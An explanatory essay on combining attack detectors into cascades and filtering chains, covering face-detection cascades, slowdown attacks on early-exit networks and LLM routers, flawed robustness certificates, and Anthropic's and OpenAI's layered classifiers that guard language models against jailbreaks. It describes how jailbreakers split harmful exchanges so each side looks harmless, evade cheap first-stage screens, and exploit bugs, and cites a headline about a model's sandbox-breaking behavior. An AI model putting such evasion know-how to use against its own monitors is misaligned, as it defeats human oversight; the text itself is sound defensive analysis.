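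People confuse the two designs because diagrams show both as boxes in a row. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a detector for radio jamming in industrial wireless networks. A lightweight first stage checks every window of measurements and escalates only suspicious ones to a second stage, which identifies the type of jamming. An adversary only needs to evade the first stage, because a jammed window that it doesn't flag never reaches the second. The paper claims instead that an adversary must evade both. It also claims that the gradients of the two stages point in opposing directions, and that this prevents anyone from evading both at once. That would be valuable in a filtering chain, but it doesn't help a confirming cascade like this one.

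### Order, cost and delay

If the thresholds stay fixed, swapping two detectors doesn't change the verdict, because A AND B is the same as B AND A, and likewise for OR. It does change the cost. Suppose the first detector in a confirming cascade costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share p of all inputs. The expected cost per input is

c₁ + p × c₂

If the detectors cost 1 and 20 units per input and the first escalates 10 percent of inputs, the average cost is 3 units, compared with 21 for running both on everything. Running the expensive detector first would cost at least 20 units on average. In general, the operator should start with the detector that has the lowest cost per input dismissed, c/(1 − p), where c is the detector's cost per input and p is the fraction of inputs it escalates. In the two-stage language-model safeguard of *Constitutional Classifiers++*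 (2026), the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10 percent of traffic, so the first stage accounts for about 77 percent of the total cost.

A filtering chain saves much less on ordinary traffic. Its second detector examines everything the first didn't block, so if the first blocks a share b, the average processing per item is c₁ + (1 − b) × c₂. If b is 1 percent, the average is 20.8 units. The chain saves more on e-mail because much of it is malicious. If the first detector blocks 65 percent of messages, the average falls to 8 units.

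Delay follows the same pattern. Most harmless inputs leave a confirming cascade after the first stage but must pass through every stage of a filtering chain. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) found that random exits or dummy computation can keep response times from revealing how far an input got, with some loss of speed.

### A cascade built to find faces

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, used a confirming cascade to find faces in photographs. Their program slides a window over the photograph at many positions and sizes, and treats each window as a separate input. An "alarm" here means that the window contains a face. The program stops processing a window as soon as any stage rejects it.

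The journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), explains why many mediocre stages can make a good detector. Suppose each of ten stages detects 99 percent of the faces that reach it and wrongly passes on 30 percent of the other windows. The rates for the whole cascade are

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

The cascade therefore detects about 90 percent of faces and wrongly flags about 0.0006 percent of other windows. Unlike the earlier AND formula, this calculation doesn't assume independence, because each stage's rate is measured only on the windows that passed the previous stages. Dependence does make the target rates harder to reach, because windows that wrongly pass the early stages are more difficult than average. Viola and Jones therefore trained each later stage on the mistakes of the stages before it.

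Their final detector had 38 stages and used 6,060 features, each comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Running every stage takes more than 80,000 operations. But on a test set with 75 million windows and 507 faces, the average window took only 270 processor instructions, because the early stages rejected nearly all windows. In a smaller test, a cascade of ten 20-feature stages was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and almost ten times faster.

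*Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, by the same two researchers, recommends cascades for tasks in which the target is very rare. Attacks are often rare too, which makes the design tempting for security. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) used a cascade to detect manipulated images, with the same product formulas and a detection rate of 97 or 98 percent per stage. By those formulas, five stages at 97 percent each would detect only 86 percent of manipulated images, even if no attacker adapted to them.

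The 2001 paper claims "statistical guarantees" that rejected regions are unlikely to contain the object, but these apply to typical pictures, not to ones made to evade detection. An attacker can look for pictures that the detector wrongly rejects, and each extra stage adds another chance of rejection. The first stage of the face detector is especially exposed because it uses only two features. One checks whether the eyes are darker than the upper cheeks, and the other whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose. Someone might be able to hide from the detector with make-up or lighting that upsets those two comparisons, without having to fool the other 6,058 features.

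### Loosening the first threshold

Viola and Jones set the threshold of their first stage low enough to pass on close to 100 percent of faces and about half of all other windows. They did this to avoid rejecting ordinary faces, but a low first threshold also makes evasion harder.

Suppose malicious inputs have a mean score of 3 on the first detector and 6 on the second, while harmless inputs have a mean of 0 on both. The scores are independent, and every variance is 1. The detectors again cost 1 and 20 units, and attacks are so rare that p is practically the first detector's false-positive rate. The whole cascade must keep false positives at 0.1 percent, so a looser first threshold requires a stricter second one. In the table, "distance" is how far an attacker must lower one score of the average malicious input to make that input pass.

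| Share escalated | Detection, no attack | Distance | Detection if the first score looks harmless | Cost per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 95.7% | 1.72 | 10% | 3 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 3.00 | 50% | 11 |
| Second detector alone | 99.8% | 2.91 | 99.8% | 20 |

Escalating half of all inputs makes the cascade about as hard to evade with small changes as the second detector alone, with a little over half the computation. Loosening the first detector doesn't fix the problem shown in the fourth column, where an attacker can make malicious inputs look just like harmless ones to that detector. The first detector then escalates these attacks only as often as harmless inputs, so the cascade detects at most a share p of them. Raising p raises this limit but gives up the savings in computation.

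An attacker who can push the first score as low as they like avoids escalation. The operator can catch some of these attacks by sending a random sample of dismissed inputs to the second stage, since the attacker can't influence which dismissed inputs are sampled. If the first stage escalates 10 percent of inputs, sampling 5 percent of the rest would add 0.9 units to the average cost and catch about 5 percent of these attacks.

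Another option is to make the first stage an OR. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes two cascades that screen sensor data from water networks for attacks and faults. The simpler one accepts any benign verdict from a fast screen as final. The other dismisses a window of data only if a second screen gives the same benign verdict, and otherwise sends it to a language model for review. An evader then has to get the same benign verdict from both screens, but the language model has to review more windows. If the fast screen fails to return an answer, the window also goes to review, so crashing that screen doesn't help an attacker.

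### Attacks on cost

A confirming cascade keeps processing low only while most inputs stop at the first stage. An attacker can try to make inputs that always reach the second stage, even if they are harmless and never raise a final alarm. Suppose the two detectors take 1 and 20 units of processing per input, and 10 percent of inputs normally reach the second. The average input then takes 3 units, while each of the attacker's takes 21. If a tenth of the traffic comes from the attacker, the average rises to 4.8 units. A filtering chain is hardly exposed to this attack, because ordinary harmless inputs already run through every detector.

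Most measurements come from *multi-exit networks*, image or text classifiers that can stop after an early layer if they are already confident. They save computation in the same way as cascades, though they aren't alarm systems. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary attacks on image classifiers don't reliably slow these networks down, and often speed them up, because a confidently wrong answer also ends the computation. Their own attack, DeepSloth, pushes every early exit towards giving all possible answers equal probability, so that no exit is confident enough to stop.

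One test used a network split between a small device and a cloud server, with a transmission delay of about 11 milliseconds. The device sent an image to the server only if the first exit's prediction had low confidence.

| Image set | Sent to the server, normally | Under attack | Average delay, normally | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
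| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |

The cost formula accounts for these figures. The first stage adds almost no delay, so the average is roughly p × 11 milliseconds.

Hong and colleagues also measured how well networks used their early exits, on a scale where 0 means that no images stop early and values near 1 mean that most stop very early. DeepSloth lowered this score by 90 to 100 percent when it made a separate change for each image, but by only 3 to 21 percent when it reused a single change across images.

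Training on manipulated images helped only partly. One undefended network scored 0.77 normally and 0.01 under attack. After training against ordinary attacks, it scored about 0.32 under attack, but its normal score fell to between 0.53 and 0.61. Training on DeepSloth images gave scores of 0.74 normally and 0.44 under attack, but left the network less protected against some attacks that cause wrong answers. For text classifiers with early exits, *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) also found that adversarial training had limits, but that cleaning up the input text was effective.

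The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that tries to drain the batteries of small devices by forcing them to run their longest computation. It also describes DeepPerform, a tool that generates slow inputs so that developers can measure the worst case before they deploy a system.

Language-model cascades have the same weakness. A cheap model answers first, and a small decision model determines whether to run a more expensive one. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) appended optimized strings of text to queries, which raised the cost in tokens (the word fragments that models process) by up to 148.9 percent and running time by up to 108.9 percent. On a set of news headlines, the attack raised the average token cost from 13.43 to 22.45, and the best of three input filters reduced it to 17.37. At its strictest setting, one filter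 stopped about 80 percent of attack inputs but also interfered with 45.5 percent of harmless ones.

Filters may do worse against attackers who know about them. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked routers, which choose between a cheap and an expensive model before either one runs. They found reusable strings that send any query to the expensive model, and showed that such strings can read naturally enough to get past filters that look for improbable text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, built a detector for these strings and reported that it caught over 99 percent of existing attacks, with an average false-positive rate below 2.5 percent. That result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch strings designed to evade it as well as fool the router.

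Hong's and Sun's groups both suggest watching for unusual escalation, for instance by flagging users whose inputs reach the later stages far more often than normal. An operator can also cap escalations, but must then decide what to do with suspicious inputs above the cap. Letting them through makes it easier for attackers to evade detection, while blocking them makes it easier for attackers to force false alarms.

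### Certificates for combined detectors

Some detectors come with a *certificate*, a proof that their output on an input x stays the same for every input within distance e of x. A certificate is valid if the output does stay the same for all of those inputs. If each detector in a combined system has a valid certificate, do these certificates give a valid one for the whole system?

If every detector has a valid certificate at x, no detector's output can change within distance e of x, so the system's verdict can't change either. Fewer certificates are enough for *monotone* rules, in which an extra detector firing never cancels an alarm. AND, OR and all k-of-n rules are monotone.

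The system's alarm is certified if the rule still raises an alarm when each detector with a certified alarm counts as 1 and every other detector counts as 0. At any input within e of x, the detectors with certified alarms still output 1, and the others output at least the assumed 0. Raising outputs can't cancel an alarm under a monotone rule, so the system still raises one. By the same argument in reverse, a pass is certified if the rule still gives a pass when each detector with a certified pass counts as 0 and every other detector counts as 1.

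Certifying an alarm therefore requires one certified detector under OR, k under a k-of-n rule and all n under AND. This test is exact for AND, because an AND system can raise an alarm on every input within distance e only if each of its detectors does too. If the certification method can prove every true claim about a single detector, the test will certify every AND system that raises an alarm on all inputs within that distance.

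For OR, one certified detector is sufficient to guarantee an alarm but not necessary, as Jonas and Evans warned. In the earlier example of two linear detectors at an angle of 120 degrees, neither detector is certified against changes of length up to 1.5, yet the OR system still raises an alarm under any such change, because evading both detectors takes a change of length 2. For certified passes, which protect against forced false alarms, the test is exact for OR but only sufficient for AND.

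These results also cover confirming cascades and filtering chains, since running the detectors in sequence gives the same verdicts as AND and OR.

### Cascades that return the first certified answer

Another kind of cascade is designed to certify more answers. It runs several classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer with its certificate. If no classifier can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last one's answer without a certificate. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that the certificate such a cascade returns can be false for the cascade as a whole, even when every individual classifier's certificates are valid.

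The paper's counterexample needs only two models and two nearby inputs. In a version with a single feature, certificates cover changes of up to 1. Model 1 raises an alarm for values of −0.7 or less, and model 2 for values below 1.2.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | pass, not certified | alarm, certified | certified alarm |
| 0.5 | pass, certified | alarm, not certified | certified pass |

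At 0, model 1 has no certificate because a change of 0.7 would make it raise an alarm. Model 2's threshold is 1.2 away, so its alarm is certified and the cascade returns it. At 0.5, model 1's threshold is 1.2 away, so its pass is certified and the cascade returns the pass. An attacker can therefore turn a certified alarm into a pass with a change of 0.5, half the distance the certificate covers.

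The change affected which model could certify its answer, and so which answer the system returned, even though each model gave the same answer as before. The proof for monotone rules doesn't cover this design, because the verdict depends on the certificates as well as on the detectors' outputs.

Mangal and colleagues then attacked published cascades of two to seven neural networks. For each image, their attack looked for a small change that made an earlier network lose its certificate or a network with a different answer gain one. The table shows four of their results, where "certified" means the share of test images that a system labelled correctly with a certificate.

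| Images and largest change per pixel | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Claimed images with a counterexample | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 11.51% | 50.13% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |

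The cascade's certificates were nearly worthless for digits. They were also false for some photographs, but much less often. The paper states that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best single network. Its results support this for seven of the eight digit settings but none of the seven photograph settings. However, accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on robustness, so the photograph cascades may be less robust than these results suggest.

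As an alternative, Mangal and colleagues proposed a weighted vote with a valid certificate. The system returns the answer with the most votes, and certifies it only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one other answer

Only uncertified classifiers can change their answers within distance e. Even if they all switched to the runner-up, the winner would still have more votes. In the two-model example with equal weights, the certified alarm at 0 and the uncertified pass each have one vote, so the system correctly withholds the certificate.

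Voting can certify more answers than a single classifier does if the classifiers overlap in the right way. Suppose three classifiers each certify the correct answer on 50 of 100 images, and exactly two of them succeed on each of 75 images. An equal vote then certifies all 75. If all three instead succeeded on the same 50 images, the vote would certify only those 50. In their first experiments, Mangal and colleagues had difficulty getting an improvement on realistic data, and they left open how to train classifiers with the right overlap.

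## Layered classifiers that guard language models

Some users may ask a language model for help with serious crimes, such as making a biological weapon. Developers train the model to refuse, but a user may find a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets around this training. Developers therefore add classifiers that examine the conversation and can cut off the response. In the terms used so far, each classifier is a detector and a blocked response is an alarm.

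The model's own refusals act as one more detector joined by OR, because a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifiers let it through. If R means that the model refuses and D that the classifiers raise an alarm, the whole system stops a request when

R OR D

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published designs for D, and they combine AND and OR in different ways.

### One classifier on each side of the model

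*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first design, which put one classifier before the model and another after it. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not instructions for making a chemical weapon. A language model uses the rules to generate training examples for the classifiers.

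Write x for the user's prompt and y for the model's response. The input classifier I receives only the prompt and the output classifier O only the response, and either can block:

I(x) OR O(y)

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, guarding a model with classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a public contest to break the system, participants found one *universal* jailbreak, a strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

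The output classifier checks the response at each token as the model writes it, and a single alarm stops the rest. Even one classifier therefore acts like an OR across tokens, because each token adds another chance of a false positive. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering an alarm, about 1 percent of harmless 1,000-token responses would be cut off.

### Why two partial views can miss what one joint view catches

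In 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported attacks that beat this design by making each side of the conversation look harmless on its own. Stricter training of the two classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because each classifier checks only one side.

For a packet of pills, "Eight" is a harmless answer to "How many are in a strip?" but a dangerous answer to "How many can a toddler take?" The answer "None" to the toddler question is harmless.

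Suppose the question-answer pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are harmless, but (x₁, y₂) is dangerous. To allow both harmless exchanges, an input classifier I must pass both questions and an output classifier O must pass both answers. I(x) OR O(y), which blocks an exchange if either classifier flags it, then also passes (x₁, y₂). It can block the dangerous exchange only by blocking at least one of the harmless ones too.

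An *exchange classifier* receives the prompt and the response together. It can give any verdict on any pair:

E(x, y)

In principle, the exchange classifier can do everything the two separate classifiers do, because I(x) OR O(y) is a function of the same pair (x, y). A trained classifier might still fall short of this. The researchers note that a developer could also keep the output classifier, giving E(x, y) OR O(y), but they tested the exchange classifier alone.

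Attacks that beat the older design also made the model less capable. When the researchers applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. This loss makes evasion less useful to attackers, because an answer that gets past the classifiers is worth less if the model has become worse at chemistry. But the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, who expected that others could find attacks that reduce accuracy less.

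### What the red teams found

Anthropic tested four designs by paying outsiders to attack them, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. These *red-teamers* received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had to find one strategy that worked on as many as possible. Language models graded each answer against a list of details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. A strategy counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if, on at least six of the eight questions, it drew out answers that scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

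| Design | Model guarded | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
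| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the two separate classifiers. It also refused about half as much ordinary traffic, so stricter filtering does not explain the lower vulnerability rate.

The counts are small, though. At the older design's rate, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the red-teamers found two. If both designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer designs, which all examine the whole exchange, gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against the older design's 13 in 695,000, and a gap that large would arise by chance between 4 and 5 percent of the time. Even this calculation treats every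 query as a separate attempt, although one red-teamer may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

The older system also guarded a different model. The researchers don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. The difference in classifier size is more serious. The older system checked responses with a small model, while the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 for the whole conversation, which is why it needed 50 percent more compute. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from judging the whole conversation together.

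For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight contest questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading lists, and paid more for universal jailbreaks. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the newer designs may be better than their rates suggest. However, Anthropic designed the classifiers, ran the contests and graded the answers, and red-teamers reported most of the attack times themselves.

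The designs are harder to compare by those times than by the rates. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions and took 27 hours each on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours each on average to find, but none yielded answers to every question at the required level of detail.

However, according to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. So even if no contestant finds a universal jailbreak, better-equipped attackers may still find one.

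### A cheap screen and a stronger check

The two-stage cascade runs a small exchange classifier E₁ on everything and a larger one, E₂, only on what E₁ flags:

E₁(x, y) AND E₂(x, y)

This is a confirming cascade, so an attacker who evades E₁ doesn't have to evade E₂. The researchers therefore set the two thresholds differently. They set E₂'s so that it would flag 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, if it ran alone. The cascade can't flag more of those conversations than that, because it needs both alarms. They then set E₁'s threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known red-team attacks, accepting that it would also escalate many harmless exchanges.

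E₁ uses a third as much compute per input as E₂ and escalates about 10 percent of traffic, so the first stage accounts for 77 percent of the total compute. Making the second stage more efficient would therefore save little.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the AND structure of the cascade accounts for only a factor of about 2. The other factor of 3 came from replacing the old classifier with a newer one, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and improving the software around it.

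Choosing E₁'s threshold from known attacks ensures that the first stage escalates similar attacks, but an adaptive attacker will look for one that is different. The vulnerability rate stayed level when Anthropic moved from the exchange classifier to the cascade, which suggests that the first-stage screen didn't introduce an obvious weakness. It could still have introduced a modest one, since the comparison rests on only two vulnerabilities for one system and five for the other.

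### A probe inside the model

The final design replaces the first stage with a *linear probe*, which needs far less computation. While a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, in each of its layers. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

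Such a probe is hard to train because the labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that harmless opening as 50 percent likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave most of the weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. This turns an OR over tokens into something closer to a score sum. Each change lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both lowered it most.

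On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4 percent of attacks. It did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one when all three were set to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and much better than combining the two text classifiers. To find out why, the researchers measured the *Spearman rank correlation* between detectors, which is 1 if two detectors rank the attacks in the same order of suspicion and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two text classifiers.

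This is the desired result, since dependence between detectors reduces the benefit of combining them. The difference appears to come from the probe's input, which was the model's activations instead of the text. All three detectors learned from the same pool of exchanges, and the probe's training labels even came from another text classifier.

But the correlation covers all the attacks, while the system's security depends on the few that both detectors miss. Two detectors could rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same hard ones. The researchers also chose each combination's weights on the same data they used to test it, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier. None of the 7,000 exchanges was made to fool the combination.

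Anthropic adds that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. Two of the three image detectors in the 2017 transfer test also examined a network's internal signals, and white-box attackers fooled both, which is a reason for caution about this claim. However, attackers can't compute gradients through a commercial language model, which makes their task harder.

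### The production design

The final system escalates an exchange if the probe's score P reaches a threshold a. It then runs the larger classifier, with score C, and blocks the response if a weighted total reaches a second threshold b:

P ≥ a AND 0.55P + 0.45C ≥ b

This design is an AND whose second condition uses a weighted sum of scores. The next table compares it with a plain AND that requires P ≥ −2 and C ≥ 0, using the published weights and made-up thresholds of a = −2 and b = 0. A positive score means harm is more likely than not.

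| Probe score | Classifier score | Weighted total | Plain AND | Weighted design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −2 | 0.75 | pass | alarm |
| −1 | 1 | −0.10 | alarm | pass |
| 3 | −5 | −0.60 | pass | pass |
| −3 | 10 | not computed | pass | pass |

In the first row, the probe's high score outweighs a classifier score that leans slightly towards harmless, so an attacker who only just fools the classifier is still caught. In the third row, the classifier's score is low enough to cancel the probe's, which is the usual weakness of adding scores. The last row shows the weakness of a confirming cascade: the classifier would have scored the exchange as almost certainly harmful, but never received it. The probe's score counts in both stages, so an attacker who can lower it makes both less likely to flag the exchange.

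Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 as a *shadow deployment*, which records what a system would block without blocking it. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

The escalation rate explains most of the compute savings. If the probe's own compute is ignored, the new system uses 5.5 percent as much compute per exchange as the larger classifier. The earlier cascade used 43.3 percent because it ran E₁ on every exchange and E₂ on a tenth of them. That is a 7.9-fold difference, and the paper reports a reduction of about 8 times relative to the cascade and 40 times relative to the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the new system uses about 1 percent of the compute needed to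 run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But when the researchers ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system does. Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05 percent a rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper reports it as a share of all queries. Some flagged queries were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the rate for harmless queries should be somewhat lower.

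Most alarms can still be false when harmful queries are rare. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the system caught every one, 98 percent of its alarms would be false. That is tolerable when an alarm only blocks one answer, but much less so if it leads to a ban.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. This was the best result of the four designs, but the final system also received the fewest queries, 198,000. At the cascade's rate, that many queries would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities, so the results don't show whether the probe made the system harder to break. They do support the conclusion that a large saving in compute didn't make it much easier to break.

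The researchers also found that software bugs could act as jailbreaks. Combining classifiers with AND or OR does not protect a system if an exchange never reaches them.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI began using a confirming cascade in 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published that July, treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which the company's rules call for additional safeguards. As *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes OpenAI's 2025 systems, a fast classifier T first determines whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology, and only then does a more expensive monitor S assess whether it is dangerous:

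T AND S

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade flags harmful exchanges, while OpenAI's flags any exchange on a given subject. A topic filter for biology escalates everything about biology, including a student's homework, so more compute goes to harmless traffic. But an attacker has to hide the subject itself to avoid escalation, which may be harder than making a dangerous biology question look innocent. Neither company has published a test comparing the two kinds of first stage.

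OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a first tier with more than one classifier. Some topical classifiers examine the conversation's text and others the model's activations, and an alarm from any of them sends the content to the second tier. That tier is a specially trained reasoning model, which places the response in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. With one classifier of each kind, the expression is

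(T_text OR T_activation) AND S

Combining the topical classifiers with OR strengthens the part of a confirming cascade that is easiest to exploit, because an attacker who wants to avoid escalation has to evade every one of them. The more often the classifiers miss the same attacks, the less protection this adds. The OR doesn't help against an attacker who can fool the reasoning model, since that model can still clear the response on its own.

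OpenAI and Anthropic now both use activations in the first stage, but they combine them with text differently. In Anthropic's system, a low probe score ends the check, whereas in OpenAI's, a text classifier can still escalate the conversation. This raises OpenAI's escalation rate, because harmless conversations that either classifier flags go to the second tier.

For higher-risk uses, Astra adds a safeguard that OpenAI first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response while a separate check runs, then either blocks it or lets it continue. The two stages again form an AND, and the pause keeps the user from reading dangerous text before the second stage finishes. A visible pause may also reveal to an attacker that the first stage fired, so the reasons for hiding which component refused apply here too.

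The company trains the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This applies to the outer OR (R OR D), where shared weaknesses would do the most damage. Separate training is sensible, but both layers still face the same attacks, and some may be hard for both to stop.

The Astra card reports tests of the safeguards as a whole. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage had blocked a request. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added countermeasures. The testing organization SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of benign requests, compared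 with 99 percent for Sol. Astra therefore missed about half as many harmful requests but blocked almost five times as many harmless ones. These figures include the model's own refusals, so they don't show how much the two-tier monitor contributed.

The expressions above describe OpenAI's monitors as of September, because OpenAI published a system card for a newer model, GPT-6.2, in November 2026.

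### Moving the threshold and softening the alarm

In the summaries of its later system cards, Anthropic writes more about its classifiers' thresholds than about how it combines the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is skilled at hacking, and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a similar margin as temporary, until the company could reduce false positives.

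Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company said the safeguards were as robust as before. If the safeguards are as robust, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since a looser threshold alone would also have let through more attacks. The evidence for unchanged robustness is Anthropic's own statement.

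When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, another Claude model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers instead. This makes false positives less harmful, because a researcher with a legitimate question gets a reply from a different model instead of a refusal. The less harm false positives do, the lower an operator can set the threshold for blocking, and the more attractive it becomes to combine detectors with OR.

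Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation for misuse just after it responds. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that these assessments only mark conversations for later review, so they aren't part of the expression that decides whether to block. On Claude Fable 5, they caught 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That rate is 20 times the production system's entire refusal rate and would be unacceptable for blocking, but a false mark here takes up a reviewer's time without changing the user's answer. The 78 percent measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss.
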